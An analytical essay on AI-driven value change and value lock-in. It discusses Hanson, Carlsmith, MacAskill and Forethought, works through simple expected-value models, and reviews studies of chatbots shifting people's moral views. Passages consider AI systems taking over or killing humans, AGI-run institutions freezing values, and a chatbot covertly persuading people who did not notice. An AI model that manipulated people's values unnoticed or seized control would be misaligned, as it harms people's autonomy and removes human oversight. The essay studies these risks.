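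Carlsmith also admits to some discomfort about this. In his next essay, he calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it identifies a real problem. In a later one, he describes how worries about AI tend to build towards distrust of more and more agents, including humans. Someone who concludes that nobody else's values are safe may start to want a great deal of power. Hanson has a similar fear, and told Grace that a civilisation which controlled its descendants tightly enough to prevent large changes might never leave the solar system and would slowly decay.

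Grace asked whether people could just delay change until they had more control over it. Hanson thought delay was unlikely to matter in the long run. He said that if people in 1960 had thought about computers for twenty years before building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much, because people often have to do a thing to learn about it. This is a fair point about computers, which people could redesign when they went wrong, but it is less persuasive about a change that hands power to successors who may not give it back. A commenter in a discussion of Hanson's view added that if civilisation may last a billion years, it is worth spending more than the next ten years learning to judge which changes are desirable.

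### Fast by whose clock?

When people object to the speed of AI-driven change, Hanson replies that he doesn't see why clock time matters. He would measure change against the events that the creatures involved experience. If AI minds thought a hundred times faster than people, a century's worth of argument would take them a year, and the change would feel no faster to them than ours does to us.

He is right for some purposes, because a fast thinker can reflect more in a week than a slow one can. If Ruth wants values to change only after their holders have considered the matter properly, she should judge the change by how much they have reflected rather than by how much time has passed.

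But Ruth will live in the same world at human speed. If she has twenty years left and values change a hundred times faster than before, she will see two thousand years' worth of change at the old rate. Hanson and Mowshowitz discussed a similar question, whether people can keep up with the economy, which Hanson said now doubles roughly every fifteen years. Hanson thought "we" could still adapt if it doubled every year. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever dominates the economy. If that means AI systems, their ability to adapt would not help a retired teacher like Ruth.

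Clock time also matters to people who care less about the distant future. Suppose Daniel discounts harm by 1 percent for each year until it happens. If human drift would destroy something he values in 1,000 years, he gives the loss about 1/23,000 of its full weight. If AI would destroy it in 50 years, he gives the loss about 61 percent of its full weight. In a passage that Ben Garfinkel discusses on the EA Forum, Hanson allows that faster change makes drift worse for people with "intermediate discount rates", like Daniel. The difference between 50 and 1,000 years wouldn't matter to someone who doesn't discount the future at all, or to someone who cares only about next week.

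Hanson thinks that altruists should discount the future according to how much has changed rather than how many years have passed. Then the two losses would count the same for Daniel as well. This seems reasonable if he discounts the future because its people will be so unlike him. If he discounts it because a war or an asteroid might wipe everyone out first, the number of years matters, and he can care more about the faster loss without any bias towards the human pace.

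None of this helps Nesov, who cares about where values end up. On that view, speed matters only if it affects the outcome, for instance by leaving people no time to notice and correct a mistake. Hanson doubts that all influence must come early. He thinks there might be a long period in which people watch how AI systems behave and reward what they like. But how many human years that period lasts would depend on the pace of change in calendar time, which he tells us to ignore.

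### Limits on human values

Grace suggested another difference to Hanson, that AI could have any values at all, whereas humans couldn't because we are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answered that humans are highly flexible, which he called the main lesson of anthropology. Garfinkel thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI systems wouldn't have to share these biases. He therefore considers AI a natural focus for anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values.

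Suppose values move 3 units in a random direction on the map of values in each generation. After *n* generations the average squared distance from the start is 9*n*, so the typical distance is 6 units after 4 generations and 30 after 100. Now suppose biology keeps human values within 10 units of where they are today, but AI values have no such limit. Human and AI values would drift about equally far for the first few generations. After 100 generations, human values would still be within 10 units, while AI values would typically be 30 units away. Ruth could therefore accept human drift and oppose AI drift even if both moved at the same pace.

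She would then face a reversal test about the limit. If she wants biology to restrict human values neither more nor less tightly than it does, she has to explain why evolution put the limit in the right place. She could more simply argue that human history shows what happens inside the limit, and she can live with most of it, while nobody knows what happens outside. She should then be equally worried about genetic engineering, which Hanson expects to make people more changeable, if it let human values go beyond the limit. If that wouldn't worry her, the limit isn't her reason for opposing AI-driven value change.

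Garfinkel doesn't think that human values have been the main cause of long-run social change. States, slavery and epidemics followed the adoption of farming, but people hadn't first become keener on hierarchy or less afraid of disease. Technology and economic pressure came first, and values adjusted. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. Somebody replied that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such cultural differences can last and be important, but thought that technology matters more over very long periods.

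He infers that no generation has ever really chosen its future, so it is misleading to say that AI would make humanity "lose control" of it. But he treats how good the outcome would be as a separate question, and thinks AI could lead to something much worse by our standards than farming was by hunter-gatherers' standards. That distinction weakens the parity argument. Even if people had no more control over past changes than they would over AI, they could still have been luckier in the results because they shared a biology with their descendants.

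Hanson's best response is that AI systems will stay close to us in practice, even if they could in principle be otherwise. He expects them to take on roles like those of humans, and companies to sell systems that act as though they share our values. We raise children in much the same way, pressing them to act as if they had our values until they do. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, likewise expects AI systems with different goals from ours to be conscious and to share many of our moral concepts. He is happy to give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who don't share his exact values.

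Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AI will fit into the human economy to claiming that its values will resemble ours. A child who learns to be polite already has a human brain, and politeness training may have a different effect on something without one. A reply under Hanson's 2012 comment similarly objects to the word "descendants", since calling a computer virus our child wouldn't be a reason to treat it like one. Anyone who calls AI our descendant has to show that it resembles our children in the respects that matter.

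Commenters on a January 2026 repost of Hanson's review argued about whether anyone could show this in advance. Falk Lieder thought our taste for ice cream was predictable. Evolution gave us detectors for things that helped our ancestors, such as sugar, and detectors that check only a few features will also respond to new things that share them. If so, researchers might be able to predict similar errors in AI and prevent them. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have foreseen poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection. Both may be right, since we can know that a mind will develop unexpected tastes without knowing which ones. This is more worrying in AI than in people if we have thousands of years of experience with people's odd tastes and hardly any with those of powerful AI.

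### The risk of violence

Many people oppose AI successors because they expect to be killed, which isn't an objection to value drift as such. Ruth has lived through sixty years of moral change without anyone trying to exterminate the old. She could reasonably accept that change and oppose another that involved mass murder, whether it came quickly or slowly. Carlsmith similarly argues that if you don't like murder and a man called Bob does, it isn't prejudice to keep your children away from him.

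Hanson disputes the facts, asking how sure we are that human descendants would spare earlier generations if culture began to change much faster. In his scenario, old and new minds would be alive at the same time and in conflict, and the new ones would be more powerful. He hopes that the old could retire and live off their investments, but says this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. He concedes that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans than a world of competing successors would.

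A commenter under Carlsmith's essay adds that AI systems may never unite against us, just as clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else but don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, discusses with Assadi the related idea that AI systems with property might hesitate to rob or kill humans for fear of being next. They also discuss the British settlers who took the Tasmanians' land and went on respecting one another's property. That case is a warning that laws protect a weak group only if the strong see it as covered by the same rules. Carlsmith similarly doubts Hanson's confidence in law, since AI systems might come to hold most of the force that backs it.

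Ruth can test how much of her opposition depends on violence by imagining a future without it. Suppose humans gradually stop having children, and AI successors let every living person die of old age in comfort. If she no longer objects, she was worried about killing, and evidence about how AI systems treat people should change her mind. If she still objects, the parity argument is relevant to her. She may mind that there are no more humans, which would be a loss even if the successors shared all her values. Or she may mind what the successors care about, which is the only one of these three objections that is about value change.

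### The charge of freezing time

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, traced fear of AI to the wish of some futurists to live forever. Every generation so far has died and left the world to its children and students, without controlling what they did with it. Nostalgebraist argued that people who expect never to die don't want to hand anything over, and that they want to "strangle posterity" and "freeze time in place".

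McKenzie (2024) disputed this on several counts in *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*. Many people in the past believed in life after death, so they didn't expect to cease to exist. Writers from centuries ago are easy to relate to, which suggests that human descendants would be far closer to us than AI would. People also change their minds while alive, as many did about gay marriage and civil rights, so moral change doesn't require anyone to die. Finally, earlier generations accepted that their children would replace them, but would almost certainly have fought a plan to let all humans die and be replaced by machines.

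The appeal to the afterlife is weak, because someone who expects to go to heaven still has to leave the farm to her son. McKenzie's claim about changing one's mind is partly right. Downey's estimates support it for views on same-sex relations, but Downey attributes most of the overall change in American opinion to generational replacement. A society of people who never died would therefore probably have changed a good deal more slowly. McKenzie expects future medicine to restore some of the mental flexibility that people lose with age, and a commenter suggested that people with more years ahead of them would have more reason to try new ideas because they could benefit from them for longer. Both effects are possible, but neither would necessarily offset this slowdown.

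McKenzie's last point, about whether parents would have accepted a successor, is the most important. Carlsmith wants us to ask nearly the same question about the Greeks, and it is a much better question than whether the successor is pleased to exist. It also shows where nostalgebraist's charge goes wrong. A person can refuse to leave the world to strangers without wanting to keep it for herself. She may be content to leave it to her grandchildren, whatever they decide to do with it, because she trusts the kind of people they are likely to be.

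The charge of status quo bias is fairer against someone who would also like to stop her grandchildren's values from changing. Even then, the fact that every generation has had to give up control doesn't show that giving it up is good. If people had never died and moral opinion changed slowly, hardly anyone would introduce death to speed it up. They might well limit how long one person could run a court or a school instead, so that younger people could take over.

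## Freezing values

A freeze would reduce the pace of value change to zero, an option nobody has had so far. Rulers have tried to make their values last, but something has always stopped them. In its analysis of lock-in, Forethought considers what these obstacles were and whether they would also stop an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

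Rulers die, and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Death may matter less than he suggests, since Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only four years longer. An AGI wouldn't age, and if it had copies in many places, some would survive any single accident or assassination.

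Many regimes fall when their own soldiers or police join a rebellion or stand aside. If AI systems that shared a regime's goals replaced its soldiers and police, the regime would no longer depend on people who might change sides.

Foreigners ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. They can also unsettle a regime just by living better. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. AGI alone wouldn't remove this obstacle to freezing values. Removing it would take a world government or something close to one, though Forethought suggests AGI could help rival states reach an agreement, because they could jointly build AI systems to enforce it.

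New technology also changes values. Farming changed them, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important. Even before then, they might matter much less if one institution were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival overtake it.

The AI systems' values might still shift as they learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could keep an original copy, restart it whenever a hard case came up and ask it to judge. It could also give many copies the same evidence in different orders and take a majority vote. If some argument kept making the systems doubt the founding values, the institution could prevent them from encountering it, or even halt philosophy altogether. Values that make no sense on reflection could last this way, because nobody would be allowed to reflect on them. Such a freeze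 prevents guided change as thoroughly as unguided change.

Forethought assumes that people will learn how to give AGI the goals they intend, and that most of the world's economic and military power would support the institution. Forethought claims that lock-in would then be feasible, but not that it is likely. It is most confident that lock-in could last for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could give up growth and research to last that long. It admits that it can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

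Hanson is sceptical of value lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks immortality is enough to freeze values. But a firm can't bring back its founders exactly as they were and ask them to inspect their successors, and Forethought's proposal depends on doing that.

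Hanson also doubts that anyone will take over the world. He finds only one route remotely adequate, a single AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else, and he thinks that is unlikely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a slower route. A government that has secured its power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty.

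But each step could fail. If each had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing ten, which would take about 10,000 years, would be 35 percent. To have a high chance of lasting millions of years, rulers would have to get better at holding on to power over time.

### MacAskill's case for keeping options open

MacAskill wants humanity to make as much moral progress as possible before any values become permanent. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, open-minded and exploratory values would be better than narrow ones, but that removing the risk would be better still.

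He doesn't think a freeze requires a dictator. Parents might one day be able to choose their children's values, and most new minds will probably be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people forming their views without too much pressure to copy their elders, and Downey's estimates of generational replacement give this some support. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt his faith, and social pressure might lead more ordinary people to make themselves unable to doubt whatever their neighbours considered decent.

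MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, debates what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also favours free speech, political experiments, and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

Hanson, who doubts that deliberation has done much to change values, replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations might itself freeze values. He had argued more fully in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a very intrusive world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small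 group could keep it going forever.

Hanson expects the long reflection to create a status quo bias in its own favour. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post on the EA Forum, also raises the worry that restricting physical progress could make people worse at reasoning and at moral progress. This is plausible, because people learn about values partly by trying things. For example, nobody could have seen that loans help farmers if all lending had been banned.

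These objections are powerful against a ban on every irreversible change, but weaker against a ban on a few acts, such as building an army of AI systems that would obey one ruler forever. Ord, whose book Hanson quotes at length, wanted only the minimum binding international rules needed to keep one or two countries from ruining humanity's future. Hanson allows that we might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many acts to forbid.

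### When waiting beats freezing

Irreversibility can explain why someone would reject both rapid drift and a freeze. For example, a society might face one moral question, with a 60 percent chance that its present answer is right. Each period is worth 10 if the society has the right answer and nothing if it has the wrong one. Freezing the present answer now has an expected value of 6 in each of two periods, or 12 in total.

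If it waits, it can also expect 6 in the first period. Before the second, a wrong answer has a 70 percent chance of being found out and corrected, while a right answer has a 20 percent chance of drifting into a wrong one. The chance of having the right answer in the second period is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

so waiting is worth 6 + 7.6 = 13.6, which is better than freezing.

Now suppose change is so fast that it destroys the means of correction. Newspapers close, courts stop hearing complaints, and nobody keeps track of who is being harmed. The chance of correcting a wrong answer falls to 10 percent, and everything else stays the same. The chance of being right in the second period is now 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and waiting is worth only 11.2.

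| What the society does | Chance of being right, period 1 | Chance of being right, period 2 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes its answer for good | 0.60 | 0.60 | 12.0 |
| Waits, and can correct errors | 0.60 | 0.76 | 13.6 |
| Waits, but drift destroys correction | 0.60 | 0.52 | 11.2 |
| Pauses for one period, then reconsiders | 0.60 | 0.88 | 14.8 |

If the pace Ruth knew was like the second row and rapid drift would be like the third, she can consistently reject both rapid drift and a freeze. She would choose a freeze over rapid drift if those were the only options.

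The last row describes a freeze that people can undo. The society keeps its answer for one period, so a right answer can't drift, but people keep arguing and can correct a wrong one at the end. This is the best of the four options. If Ruth objects to a freeze only because it is permanent, she should welcome this pause. If she rejects it too, she needs another reason, such as Hanson's fear that the pause would never end.

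The result also depends on how confident the society is. Let *p* be the chance that its present answer is right, *c* the chance of correcting a wrong answer and *d* the chance of losing a right one. Waiting is better when

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pd*

If the same chances apply in every later period, the chance of being right under continued change approaches *c*/(*c* + *d*), which is 0.78 when errors are correctable and 0.33 when they mostly aren't. So a society that was 90 percent sure of its answer should freeze it in either case. But many people in 1850 would have been just as sure of theirs.

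Refusing every freeze may not be possible in the long run, because somebody else may impose one. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year that some group would lock in its values, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be 63 percent, and within 5,000 years over 99 percent. MacAskill notes that not locking in your own values can therefore look reckless, because a fascist regime might later take over. A fascist could reason the same way about democracy, so by this argument everyone has a motive to act first. Ruth would do better to look for a way to prevent other people's freezes without imposing her own.

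### Fixing a procedure instead of a view

MacAskill calls this problem the lock-in paradox: we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. An article in Prospect endorses a solution along these lines, in which a society would commit itself to "meta-values" rather than to a particular political, sexual or religious morality. Meta-values are principles and dispositions, such as reason, reflection and empathy, that help a society improve its views.

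Permanently fixing a procedure can also freeze values. Suppose that in 1850 Ruth's country had permanently adopted the rule that only a majority vote of men who owned property could change the law. Those men could still have banned the cane or freed slaves, so the rule wouldn't have frozen views on particular issues. But women could never have gained the vote, because the rule would have frozen a moral view about whose judgment counts.

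The country could instead have let voters change the voting rule. Women and poorer men might then have gained the vote, as they did in many countries. But the voters might also have abolished voting, and their descendants would have had no way to restore it. A procedure that can change everything can also destroy itself, so Ruth has to make some part of it unchangeable if she wants a guarantee against lock-in.

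She can try to freeze as little as possible. The best things to freeze are those that keep *c* high, such as the freedom to object, access to records of how the law has affected people, and the right to reopen a decision. If these turn out to be mistakes, people will still be able to say so. They aren't neutral, since someone who thinks blasphemy should be a crime will see a permanent right to object as favoring the other side. She would have to justify this small freeze by the larger ones it prevents.

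The reversal test also applies to how hard a procedure is to change. If changing it takes a two-thirds vote, would 60 percent be better, or 75? Someone who rejects both might say that two thirds is just the figure people managed to agree on. That is a good reason to keep it, but not a reason to think it is the best figure.

Another option is to give commitments an expiry date. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection that includes MacAskill's essay on lock-in, lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. Suppose a ban on some irreversible act lapses after thirty years unless two thirds of voters renew it. In Hanson's static world, a small group could veto any proposal to end the long reflection. Under the expiry rule, a minority could block the ban's renewal but couldn't extend the ban. People might keep renewing it out of habit, but each renewal would require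 a new vote.

### Whether AI systems hold values in place

AI systems could slow value change without anyone intending it. A model learns from what people have written and from their judgments of its answers, and gives moral advice to millions of people. If the advice reflects old values and people follow it, those values may last longer than they otherwise would.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to study this. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train 18 language models, two for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. They then set three tasks for methods of training an AI on human preferences: keeping up with values as they changed from century to century, anticipating later values, and interacting with simulated people whose values shifted in response to the AI's answers.

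Some methods retrained the AI on each century's preferences, while others trained it on a forecast that extended the recent trend. Retraining got the highest score for anticipating later values, 31.7, compared with 30.1 for the more elaborate kind of forecasting under the same training technique. On the task with two-way influence, the elaborate forecasts scored 39.0 and retraining scored 36.7, but retraining scored 38.6 with a different technique. The researchers call the results exploratory. Nearly all the text was in English, and the historical models reflected the trends in values only to a limited extent.

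The scoring has a more basic problem for Ruth's purposes. An AI did well on the second and third tasks if it, or the simulated people it influenced, came close to the values of later centuries, whether people had adopted those values carelessly or reached them by reflection. A method could therefore get a perfect score without helping to tell guided change from unguided change.

In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models keep up with changes in opinion. They asked six models to estimate how people in 72 countries had answered survey questions in an earlier and a later year. Where opinion had shifted, both of a model's estimates were closer to the answers from just one of the two years in 80 to 87 percent of cases. The models tended to get the direction of large shifts right but underestimate their size. When the researchers didn't mention a year,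 the estimates matched the newest survey best in only 46 to 48 percent of cases.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with successive waves of surveys and found the answers closer to contemporary opinion than to older opinion. They suggest this may be because the people who rate models' answers during training are contemporary too. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be closer to recent opinion on average and still be out of date on many questions. Neither finding shows that models argue for older views, since a model can wrongly estimate what Canadians think about abortion without recommending what they used to think.

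There is better evidence that models can change people's moral judgments. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from rules that nobody should break, and the other argued for whatever would do the most good overall. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by about 1.0 in how strongly they favoured good results. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.5 and 0.7. The dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may just have remembered their earlier answers. However, a second experiment also found effects on people's views of public policies.

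In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot could push the same people's moral views in opposite directions. They asked 53 participants to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings often move that way without any persuasion, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

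These experiments suggest that AI could speed up or slow down value change, depending on which principles its makers choose and whether they revise them. The experiments don't show that the changes were guided. Participants in the second study found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, and apparently didn't notice that it was trying to influence them. Researchers could tell participants afterwards how the chatbot was instructed, give them the best arguments on the other side, and see whether they kept their new ratings.

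Influence can also run in both directions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each gather evidence about some quantity and consult the same AI. The AI learns from their beliefs and reports back a combined estimate. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives each person's belief and *b* the weight each person gives the AI's. The group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if

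*nab* > 1

With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. If the product is below 1, people's own observations eventually lead them to the truth. Real people may give less weight to an opinion averaged over a larger group, and they can check facts elsewhere. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, and some people would deny that questions about ultimate values have one.

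The researchers then used a language model to simulate 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that based its views on theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new outside evidence, so little could make their opinions diverge again.

Results from real conversations were less consistent. In about a year of ChatGPT records from 167,062 people, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell among those using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount.

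The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may have begun using the newer versions for different tasks, and someone can write about fewer moral topics without changing their moral views. A chatbot company could get clearer evidence by keeping a random group of users on an older version, moving everyone else to the new one, and regularly asking both groups the same moral questions.
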